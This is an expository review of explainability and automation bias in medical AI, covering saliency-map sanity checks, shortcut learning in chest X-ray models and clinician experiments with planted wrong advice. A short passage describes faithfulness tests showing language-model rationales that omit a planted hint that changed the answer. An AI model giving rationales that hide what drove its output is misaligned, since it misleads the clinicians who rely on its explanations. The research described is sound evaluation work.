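During training, a prototype model stores a set of typical images or parts of images. For a new patient, it calculates how similar the scan is to each of them and combines the similarities into a prediction. Nicolson and colleagues gave sonographers a model of this kind. The comparison produces the prediction, which is the property Rudin wants from an interpretable model, but the network measures similarity using its own internal features. It might treat two scans as similar because they came from the same machine, while a doctor who sees them side by side assumes the resemblance is anatomical.

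A search procedure finds a counterfactual by changing the input until the output crosses a threshold, then reports the smallest change it has found. If the sepsis alert fires at 0.25, the example above has two equally short counterfactuals, both true of the model. Removing either the fever (output 0.20) or the lactate order (output 0.10) would have prevented the alert. If the screen showed only the fever, the alert would seem medically sound, but seeing only the lactate order might help the doctor realise that the alert depended on her own suspicion of sepsis.

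A language model writes its rationale the same way it writes the rest of its text, by predicting one word or part of a word at a time. Only reasons written before the answer can influence it, and even those may not describe the computation that produced it. Ratings of medical correctness, such as those for the electrocardiogram explanations, don't test whether a rationale describes that computation.

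A faithfulness test changes part of a case and compares the effect on the model's answer with the effect on its rationale. Suppose researchers add the sentence "the referring doctor suspects a blood clot in the lung" to 100 cases, and the model switches its answer to a blood clot in 30 of them. If only five of those 30 rationales mention the referring doctor, the other 25 omit the information that changed the answer. A clinician who read one of those 25 would see a plausible list of symptoms and have no reason to suspect that a hint had influenced the answer. The test can detect omissions only for the hints that researchers think of adding, so a good result would not show that the rationales are complete.

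### Maps that survive a scrambled model

The standard faithfulness test for saliency maps dates from 2018. Adebayo, Gilmer and their co-authors reasoned that an explanation of a model should change when the model does. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and checked whether the maps changed. In a second test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps could not explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

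Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and its combination with Grad-CAM failed because their maps hardly changed in the first test, even when the network had lost everything it had learned. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The positive and negative values in its maps became scrambled almost immediately, but a person could still make out the bird from the photograph in them.

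The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines in any image without training. A neat outline of the ribs and lungs would look reasonable to a radiologist whatever the model had learned, so her impression that a map makes sense is weak evidence that it is faithful to the model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found a weakness in the test: its result depends on the task. When the experiments used images that contained two objects, only one of which determined the label, guided backpropagation passed, as did plain gradients. One possible reason is that a faithful map and an outline of the object look alike when an image contains a single prominent object.

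Researchers still use the 2018 test on new designs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new kind of image model. The model's maps changed a great deal after randomisation, and the paper concluded that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees." That conclusion is too strong, because a program that turned the model's weights into a random pattern would also produce a new map every time the weights changed. Passing the test rules out one kind of failure, but a method that passes may still have others.

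### Outlines drawn by radiologists

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) asked whether heatmaps mark the place where a radiologist would find the disease. Their study, *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in October 2022, covered seven saliency methods and ten findings, such as a collapsed lung or fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding as the reference, and a separate group of radiologists did the same as a human benchmark. The team then measured how much each map overlapped with the reference outline and how often the map's brightest point lay inside it (the hit rate).

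Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average about a quarter worse than that of the benchmark radiologists. In the preprint, its hit rate was 29% worse on average and 66% worse for lung lesions. It did worst on findings that were small, complex in shape or present in several places. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the lung's air spaces, its overlap was better than the radiologists'.

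The result for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, is harder to interpret. The model detected them very well, with an AUC of 0.969. AUC, the area under the curve, is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen image with the finding than to one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the map's brightest point lay on the device only 36% of the time. The map may misrepresent a model that detects devices properly, or it may accurately show that the model relies on something else that X-rays of patients with devices have in common. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a poor map from a poor model.

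The main comparison also used only images in which the model had correctly detected the finding. This was a fair way to avoid penalising the maps for the model's mistakes, but the results don't show whether maps look different when the prediction is wrong, which is what the doctor needs to know. Grad-CAM's maps tended to locate findings less accurately when the model was less confident, which is when its predictions most needed checking.

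A different measure can change the ranking. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning in medical imaging* (2024) used one that starts with only the parts of an image that a map rates as important and records the model's prediction as more of the image is restored. On chest X-rays, Grad-CAM scored 0.594, a random mask 0.683, and a variant of Integrated Gradients 0.735. The paper also describes Grad-CAM's maps as visually more focused and advises caution with the measure. The two studies used different models, so their results don't directly contradict each other, but a developer could truthfully report either that Grad-CAM did best or that it did worse than a random mask.

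Researchers still use the radiologists' outlines. *MedicalPatchNet* (2026) uses them to compare Grad-CAM's maps with those of its own model, which explains its predictions through patches of the image. This design addresses the concern about faithfulness, but the outlines can still only show whether a map marks the right place.

### Shortcuts that researchers planted

One way to distinguish a faulty explanation map from a faulty model is to train a model with a known fault. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag to every hand X-ray of a child who had not reached puberty, so that a model trained to estimate bone age would learn the tag instead of the bones. Other models learned a striped pattern or a blurred background.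 The team counted a model as faulty if adding the tag, stripes or blur to an image moved the prediction to the matching class more than 85% of the time, and as normal if this happened less than 10% of the time.

They then compared maps using a similarity score on which 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. When the hand X-rays contained the tag, the faulty model's maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 across the four methods when compared with an ideal map that marks only the tag. An engineer who already suspected the tag could therefore confirm the suspicion. But the normal model's maps scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal map, although that model did not depend on the tag, so the engineer might also have judged a sound model faulty. All the methods did poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

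The fault is harder to detect for an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without it. On these images, similarity scores between the faulty and normal models' maps were 0.35 to 0.39 for three methods and 0.75 for guided backpropagation. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal the fault. They class the lower scores as weak similarity, however, so the maps did differ, and the conclusion is less obvious than it sounds. In practice, though, the engineer would have only the faulty model and no normal one to compare it with.

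The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model themselves, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed model for use. Among participants who had not been warned about shortcuts, the median rating for the faulty model was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds tested, which was lower but not a rejection. Participants who had been warned rejected the model only when they had a concept-based explanation, giving it a median rating of 2. Explanations of this kind measure how strongly the output depends on a concept that someone has named in advance, so they can only reveal a shortcut that someone has already thought of.

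*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some post-hoc explanations may expose unknown shortcuts, and proposes a way to compare how well very different kinds of explanation do this. The disagreement is partly about whether the explanations contain the relevant information. Even if they do, a person may not notice it.

### Real faults that inspection exposed

Developers have found serious faults by looking inside models. Caruana and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2015, as Padmanabhan and colleagues recount. A model had learned to predict a lower risk of complications for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. This was accurate in the records, because hospitals treated these patients so aggressively that they did better than others. But a hospital that used the score to decide who could safely go home would have denied them the care that kept their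 risk low. Caruana's team found the pattern by using models that people could read. More testing on similar records would probably have missed the fault, because the prediction was correct there.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of images were positive for pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% were. The network reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from these two sources combined, but only 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. Ranking the New York and NIH images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

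To test whether the network used this difference, the team built training sets of 20,000 patients with the same overall rate of pneumonia but a different split of cases between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training | AUC on new images from the same hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an image's hospital of origin predicted the diagnosis, the better the model scored on images from the hospitals where it was trained and the worse it scored on images from elsewhere. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia, but the gap in the second row is too large to attribute to chance.

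Heatmaps played a limited part in this discovery. The team made them for a separate network trained to recognise the hospital, and they highlighted a metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right. But the network did not need the token, since on average 36 of the 49 regions into which it divided an image were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. A pneumonia model's heatmap could therefore highlight the lungs even if the model was relying on features that identify the hospital.

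Even within Mount Sinai, a network made no errors in separating X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers published many models that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays. The training data often combined COVID-19 images from one source with other images from elsewhere, so any difference between the sources also predicted the label. The University of Washington's Allen School (2021) reports that Su-In Lee's team there found models that relied on features such as text markers instead of signs of disease.

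Team members Alex DeGrave and Joseph Janizek first tested the models on new datasets and found that they performed worse. They then looked for the cause using saliency maps, generative methods that transform images, and manual edits to the images. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted text, arrows or the corners of the image. The edits provided a check on the maps, because if removing an arrow changes the score, the arrow affected the score.

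These models probably harmed few patients. DeGrave thought that clinical use was "rare or nonexistent", according to Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts That Could Lead to Misdiagnosis*, although multiple hospitals had deployed at least one of the models for unclear purposes. The problem also occurs beyond chest X-rays. In *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine*, Petersen, Potdevin and colleagues (2022) list a hip-fracture model that relied mainly on patient traits and hospital processes and very little on the X-ray, and a skin-cancer model that responded to surgeons' pen marks.

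### What the developers had

In the X-ray cases, researchers had data from a second hospital and learned that something was wrong when performance dropped. They could also retrain a network under altered conditions, or change an image and run the model again. In the asthma case, people who knew how hospitals treated these patients could work out why the pattern was misleading.

A clinician facing one patient usually has one image, one prediction and one heatmap. If the map highlights a corner of the X-ray, she has good reason to distrust the prediction. If it highlights the lungs, she has learned much less, because that region may also contain traces of the hospital that took the image. She can't learn from the map how the model performs elsewhere. Developers who know that the model relies on such traces could fix it or tell her which images it can't handle, and either would help her more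 than a heatmap.

Some shortcuts would go undetected even in a test at another hospital. Zech and colleagues give the example of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A model might learn to detect the tube instead of the condition. Since hospitals everywhere use chest tubes, the model could do well in external validation and then miss pneumothorax in emergency patients who haven't yet been treated. On images of treated patients, the prediction would be right, and a heatmap would expose the shortcut by highlighting the tube. A developer who reviewed images from both groups could catch the fault, but a doctor looking at an untreated patient's image would see a negative result with no tube highlighted and nothing obviously wrong.

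None of these tests can show how clinicians respond to an explanation. A doctor may ignore a faithful map, or an unfaithful one may happen to draw her attention to a lesion she had missed. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. Another 90 papers were excluded after a full reading because no health professional had evaluated the explanations.

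## Experiments on how clinicians use correct and incorrect advice

Researchers study how clinicians respond to a system's errors by running experiments in which some of the advice is wrong. To see what the results mean for patients, suppose a doctor working alone is right in 75% of cases. After correct advice she is right in 88%, and after incorrect advice in 45%. If a is the share of cases in which the system is right, then

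accuracy of doctor with system = 0.88 × a + 0.45 × (1 − a)

If a system is right 85% of the time, it gives correct advice in 850 of 1,000 cases and incorrect advice in 150. The clinician gets 748 cases right after correct advice and about 68 right after incorrect advice, for a total of roughly 816, or 82%. This is better than she would do alone, but worse than the 85% she would reach by always following the system.

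| System's accuracy | Doctor alone | Doctor with system |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 86% |
| 85% | 75% | 82% |
| 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 60% | 75% | 71% |

Correct advice raises the clinician's chance of being right by 13 percentage points and incorrect advice lowers it by 30, so she needs about 2.3 pieces of correct advice to make up for each incorrect one. Her gain from the advice therefore disappears once the system's accuracy falls to about 70%. To be more accurate than the system when it is 85% accurate, she would have to be right in more than 68% of the cases where its advice is wrong.

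The calculation assumes that her two success rates stay the same however often the system errs, though a doctor who has seen many errors may grow warier. It also compares the 45% with her average over all cases, but systems often fail on hard cases, where she would do worse even without advice. If she would have been right alone in only 55% of the cases the system gets wrong, then bad advice lowers her accuracy on them by 10 points, not 30. An experiment can measure this effect only if it also records clinicians' decisions on the same cases without advice, and several well-known experiments don't.

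### Incorrect advice on X-rays and skin lesions

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) tested whether doctors use advice differently when told it comes from a machine. They recruited 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Every doctor saw eight X-rays, each with a short patient history and a suggested diagnosis. Six of the diagnoses were correct and two were incorrect. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some doctors it came from an AI system and the others it came from an experienced radiologist.

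Radiologists rated the advice as worse when it was labelled as coming from AI. The label did not significantly affect the accuracy of participants' final diagnoses, but incorrect advice sharply lowered accuracy in both groups. These radiologists would have appeared sceptical of AI on a questionnaire, but they followed its incorrect advice as readily as a colleague's.

Among radiologists, 28% got both of the cases with incorrect advice wrong and another 28% got both right. Among the other doctors, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Gaube and colleagues call those who got both wrong susceptible, but two cases are weak evidence for that. Nobody in the experiment read the X-rays without advice, and a doctor who would be right 60% of the time alone would get both cases wrong 16% of the time. Incorrect advice was especially harmful when the disease was in a place readers commonly overlook,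 such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs.

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 302 participants from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. They sorted images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first alone and then with support from a neural network. When the screen showed the network's probability for each diagnosis, accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. A single probability of cancer didn't help participants choose among the seven diagnoses, and similar past images didn't help either. Participants took about 16 seconds to work through the similar images, compared with under five for the probabilities, and increasingly ignored the images.

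The researchers then altered the network's output. Whenever it gave the highest probability to the correct diagnosis, they switched the probabilities so that a random incorrect one ranked highest. Among the 155 participants in this part, accuracy rose by a median of 9.5 points with the normal network but fell by a median of 6.3 points with the altered one. Accuracy fell at every level of experience, and all participants had given an answer before they saw the advice.

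Experts changed their first diagnosis in 14.7% of cases, and the least experienced participants did so in 26.0%. Confident experts gained nothing from the network, so Tschandl and colleagues suggest that they ignore it. But the team inferred confidence from how quickly participants answered, and doctors can answer quickly for other reasons.

*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025) reports a similar overall result with a newer model. With the model's help, 41 clinicians improved from 69% to 80% on the same kind of seven-way task. The model alone scored 81%, so the clinicians did not measurably improve on it.

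In a 2021 pilot, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, 50 general practitioners answered questions about skin lesions before and after seeing fictitious AI output. When the output was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct management plans by 29, but the doctors' confidence in their decisions rose by 5.7 points. This is worrying because a doctor who feels surer after bad advice has less reason to ask a colleague.

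### Mammograms and the size of the drop

The figures in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) may be the most quoted on automation bias in medicine. In the experiment, 27 radiologists assigned 50 mammograms to categories of BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides the patient's further care. A purported AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its suggestions were correct for the first ten, which helped build the radiologists' trust, and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

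The table shows the results alongside those of *Impact of a deep learning assistant on the histopathologic classification* (2020), in which pathologists classified liver cancers.

| Readers and cases | Alone | After correct advice | After incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms, inexperienced radiologists | not measured | 80% | 20% |
| Mammograms, moderately experienced | not measured | 81% | 25% |
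| Mammograms, very experienced | not measured | 82% | 46% |
| Liver cancer, easier cases | 92% | 98% | 65% |
| Liver cancer, hardest cases | 76% | 95% | 31% |

Every mammogram reading came with a suggestion, so the figures don't show how much worse readers did with bad advice than they would have done alone. The study also had only five very experienced readers, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the journal's publisher. Readers' overall accuracy depends heavily on how often the system errs. With 12 errors in 40 suggestions, the inexperienced readers would be right about 62% of the time. If the system erred once in 20 and readers responded in the same way, they would be right about 77% of the time.

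By a rough break-even calculation from the liver figures, a model would help the pathologists on the hardest cases if it were right more than about 71% of the time. On the easier cases it would have to be right about 80% of the time, because the pathologists already score 92% unaided, so correct advice can add little and wrong advice can do more harm. The true thresholds may differ, since the unaided scores cover all cases of each kind, not just those the model got wrong.

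Experience protected readers better against incorrect advice in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers checked brain scans for aneurysms, bulges in an artery that can burst. When the software had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers correctly called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without the software. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without the software.

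These are errors of commission, but errors of omission can be just as harmful in screening, where a missed cancer may go unnoticed until the next appointment. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study in which the median reader's sensitivity fell from 71% to 39% when the software wrongly suggested there was nothing to find.

### Doctors who ignore good predictions

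Results like these suggest that clinicians defer too much, but economists who studied radiologists reached nearly the opposite conclusion. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment that gave professional radiologists different sets of information. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, but contextual information about the patient did. A version of the paper dated August 2026 keeps this conclusion.

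Agarwal and colleagues attribute the missing gain to two mistakes. Radiologists give the prediction too little weight, and they treat it as independent of what they saw themselves. An invented example shows why the second mistake matters. A patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia, which is odds of 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in those without, and the model's output is also four times as likely in patients with pneumonia. If the two pieces of evidence were independent, the odds would become 16 to 9, a probability of 64%. But if the model is reacting to the same shadow, its output adds no information, and the odds are 4 to 9, or 31%. A radiologist who still treats the two as independent counts the shadow twice and overestimates the probability of pneumonia.

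*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) calls this underweighting automation neglect, meaning that people hold on to their first assessment even though the AI is often more accurate than they are. It finds the pattern in both its own experiment and the radiologists' data.

Doctors may follow AI advice both too much and too little because they can't tell good suggestions from bad ones. For example, a doctor who moves halfway towards every suggestion moves too little when the advice is better than her own judgement and too far when it is worse. An experiment with many planted errors would then mostly reveal over-reliance, while one that uses a good model's unaltered advice would mostly reveal under-reliance. If this explanation is right, telling doctors in general to trust AI more, or less, would reduce one error but increase the other.

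Because of these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues think it would usually be best to assign each case to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance. Someone would have to know in advance which cases to give to the AI, and the hospital would have to accept that no doctor would read them.

AI assistance also affects individual clinicians very differently, which average results don't show. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) covered 140 radiologists and 15 chest X-ray tasks. Years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how assistance affected them. A hospital that gave the software only to junior staff, assuming they need it most, could therefore leave out radiologists who would benefit more.

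The wider literature is just as mixed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, found nine studies in which experts and non-experts benefited about equally, six in which non-experts benefited more and two in which experts benefited more. Of the 11 studies of behaviour, four found that experts followed the system's advice less often than non-experts, and seven found no clear relationship.

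### Pathologists against a countdown

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) studied estimates instead of diagnoses. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. Laboratories need this figure because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can miss a mutation. The experts judged 20 images alone, then judged the same 20 at least two weeks later with a prediction from a real cell-detection model. They had ten seconds per image for half of the images.

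The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, but it still improved the experts' estimates on average. Without a time limit, their estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points alone and 11.7 with the model. With a countdown, they were off by 15.3 points alone and 12.2 with the model.

The team then classed an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true value, because one common genetic test needs at least that proportion. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, an expert crossed this threshold to agree with the model. The model was right in 29 of these and wrong in 38. The study's 7% automation bias rate is those 38 as a share of all assisted estimates. The rate would be higher as a share of the cases where the model was wrong and the expert had been right.

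The model reduced the average error, but these reversals did slightly more harm than good. Both can happen because a large improvement far from the threshold changes no decision, while a small shift close to it can. Which of the two measures matters depends on how the laboratory uses the number.

Some of the 38 reversals may have occurred for reasons other than the model. People who estimate the same image twice, weeks apart, give somewhat different answers, so some estimates near 25% will cross that threshold by chance. The experiment had no group that repeated the task without the model. Everyone worked alone first and with the model second, so practice might also explain part of the improvement.

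There were 19 harmful reversals under time pressure and 19 without it. But the assisted estimates in those cases were further from the truth under time pressure, off by 27.8 points compared with 19.4. In a statistical model of the final estimates, the weight on the AI's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under time pressure, while the weight on the expert's own estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. More experienced participants relied on the AI somewhat less.

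Rosbach and colleagues also measured reliance with a variant of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1:

reliance = |final − initial| / (|final − advice| + |final − initial|)

This variant can make moving away from the advice look like partly following it. If an expert first says 30%, sees a prediction of 50% and then says 20%, the ordinary weight of advice is −0.5, which is negative because she moved away from the advice, but the variant gives 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25. The weights estimated in the statistical model don't have this problem, and they also put the AI's influence at nearly half, so the finding of moderate reliance doesn't depend on the variant.

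### Outcomes that contradict the AI

In most of these experiments, nobody told the clinicians whether they had been right. In practice, doctors see some of their patients recover and others not, and they might learn from this when to stop believing a system. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this possibility in two experiments with 223 physicians recruited online.

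Each physician treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and saw at once whether the patient recovered. The labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 other physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it.

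| | Labelled "high" | Labelled "low" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | no difference |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness (0–100) | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 for both |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | no difference |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 for both |

In the first experiment, the average physician withheld the effective drug from about ten more patients in the "low" group than in the "high" group, although the "low" group would have responded just as well. Since the drug raised the chance of recovery by 50 percentage points, this meant about five fewer recoveries out of 30 patients.

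Part of the failure to learn may come from the physicians' own choices. A physician who treats 27 of 30 "high" patients sees only three go untreated, which is too few to show what happens without the drug. This doesn't explain the failure in the "low" group in the second experiment. There the average physician treated about 11 patients and left 19 untreated, and could have seen that both groups did equally well. The physicians still rated the useless drug at 47 out of 100.

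The AI's labels were the only difference between the two groups of patients, so they must explain the gap in ratings. They can't explain the belief that a useless drug works, which psychologists also find in people given no advice, particularly when most patients recover anyway. The experiments had no group of physicians without labels, so they can't show whether the AI made that belief stronger.

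Vinas and colleagues consider that the physicians may have had good reason to defer to the classification. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, nobody had warned them that the classification might be wrong, and their training teaches them to follow tested protocols unless they have strong reason not to. Deferring was sensible at first. It is harder to defend after 60 patients, and the ratings measured what the physicians now believed about the drug, not what a protocol would have them do. A real doctor would know more about each patient, which should make learning easier, but would usually wait weeks for an outcome instead of a second, which should make it harder.

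The Toronto clinicians hoped to develop a feel for when a tool works by using it. Most of the physicians in this experiment did not develop one, even though they had quick and complete feedback.

### Advice from chatbots

Doctors can question a language model and argue with it, which might make its errors easier to expose. The first randomised trials tested only whether access helps. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh and colleagues (2024) gave 50 physicians written cases and let half of them use GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who didn't have it. As with Agarwal's radiologists, many doctors got little from the good advice available to them.

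A second trial by Goh and colleagues (2025), *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, tested decisions about patient management rather than diagnosis. Among 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case. They did about as well as GPT-4 alone. Management questions often have several acceptable answers, so a list of considerations may be easier to use than a rival diagnosis, but this is a guess because the two trials also differed in their cases and scoring.

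Neither trial included planted errors, but *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) did. In this study, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put mistakes into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for those with unaltered recommendations.

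All of these models are out of date, and a current one would give wrong advice less often. That should raise the average score, but we still wouldn't know how doctors would respond to the remaining errors. *Augmentation or erosion* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language makes automation bias more likely, but notes that the studies it found had not tested this directly. A fair test would compare how doctors respond to the same wrong diagnosis when it is given as a label alone and when it is given in a confident paragraph.

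Experimenters need to separate errors that advice causes from errors that doctors would have made anyway. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), a simulation with residents in breast imaging, counts any answer that matches the AI's incorrect suggestion as automation bias, so it includes residents who would have made the same mistake alone. If 20% would have done so, a measured rate of 40% would be twice the actual effect of the advice.

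### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

Making clinicians decide before they see the advice does not always prevent wrong advice from misleading them. Tschandl's participants answered first and were still misled by the sabotaged network, and the general practitioners, who also answered first, were misled by wrong output. These studies can't show whether deciding first helps, because no participants saw the advice before answering.

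*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI advice. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found it less useful, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

When clinicians agree less with all advice, poor systems do less harm but good ones also bring less benefit. The doctor in the earlier example scores 75% alone, 88% after correct advice and 45% after incorrect advice. If deciding before she sees the advice halves its influence in both cases, she scores 81.5% after correct advice and 60% after incorrect advice. Her overall accuracy then falls from 82% to 78% with a system that is right 85% of the time, but rises from 71% to 73% with one that is right 60% of the time. Both results move closer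 to the 75% she scores alone because deciding first weakens correct and incorrect advice equally.

Some designs force people to reflect, for instance by making them wait for the advice or ask for it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three such designs on 199 members of the public, who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. The designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, and those who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others. Volunteers' meal choices are also very different from decisions on a hospital ward, where alert fatigue suggests that doctors will find ways round prompts that irritate them.

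Displaying uncertainty would let doctors focus their scepticism on the advice most likely to be wrong, provided that wrong answers come with low probabilities. Tschandl's participants were more likely to give up their own diagnosis when the network gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than theirs. When the researchers deliberately altered the output to give a wrong diagnosis the high probability, this sensible habit led participants into error. A model can also give wrong diagnoses high probabilities without tampering when it is used on patients unlike those in its training data.

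Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or displays of uncertainty. Of those 53, 38 reported benefits for understanding or accuracy, and 22 found that some formats added mental effort or led people to rely on the system too much, often because they read more certainty into the display than it warranted. Some studies found both. The review groups confidence scores with heatmaps and similar cases, so the counts don't show how well displays of uncertainty work by themselves.

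Almost everybody recommends training as the remedy. Gaube and colleagues propose a set of practice cases that would show doctors where a system is strong and where it is weak. The choice of cases matters, because Dratsch's readers also had practice cases and saw the system get all ten right. General instruction may not be enough either. Every doctor in Qazi's trial had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. The trial included no untrained doctors, so it can't show whether they would have done worse.

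Of these remedies, only uncertainty estimates can give a doctor new information about whether a particular piece of advice is wrong, and only when the model's probabilities are good. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026) found that some radiology residents who changed a first reading after seeing AI output did so because it had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked. This is encouraging, perhaps because they could check the finding against the image. When only the residents' confidence changed, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than themselves.

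### What written and displayed cases leave out

Strong and colleagues count 121 of their 140 studies as reporting benefits, but they warn against reading this as an estimate of how well clinicians and machine-learning systems work together. The studies measured very different things, mostly over short periods and on single tasks, and few tracked patient outcomes. Of the 57 that measured trust, 41 relied on self-reports, which Gaube's experiment with radiologists showed to be a poor guide to behaviour.

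The artificial setting of a vignette study could bias the results in either direction. Doctors may catch fewer errors than they would at work because they can't call a colleague or repeat a blood test, or they may catch more because nobody interrupts them. Researchers have therefore also tested how clinicians respond to unsafe dosing advice in simulated wards. A single session also can't reveal slow changes, such as a loss of skill after months of using a system.

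The measured rate of over-reliance also depends on how the incorrect advice is produced. Tschandl's team chose incorrect diagnoses at random, which probably made some of them easy to dismiss. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mostly with nurses, used cases drafted by ChatGPT, and a physician checked that each recommendation was as correct or incorrect as the researchers intended. Over-reliance would have been lower with more absurd errors and higher with subtler ones, so the percentage from any such study depends on its errors as much as on its participants. Rosbach's study avoids this problem by using mistakes that a real model made.

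Disease is also usually far more common in these experiments than in practice. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, set out to study how this affects readers, using equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer. If software has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, then 90% of its alarms are true in such a set, but only about 4% are true in a screening programme where five women in 1,000 have cancer. Readers who learn to trust the alarms in the experiment would be wrong to trust them as much in screening.

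Errors in the advice are unrealistically common for much the same reason. Doctors in Gaube's study received incorrect advice in a quarter of cases, and those in Dratsch's study received it in 30% of cases after the practice set. People who notice a run of mistakes may become suspicious, in which case the experiments understate how much doctors would defer to a system that seldom fails. Or the number of errors may exaggerate the total harm, even if doctors respond to each one as they would in practice.

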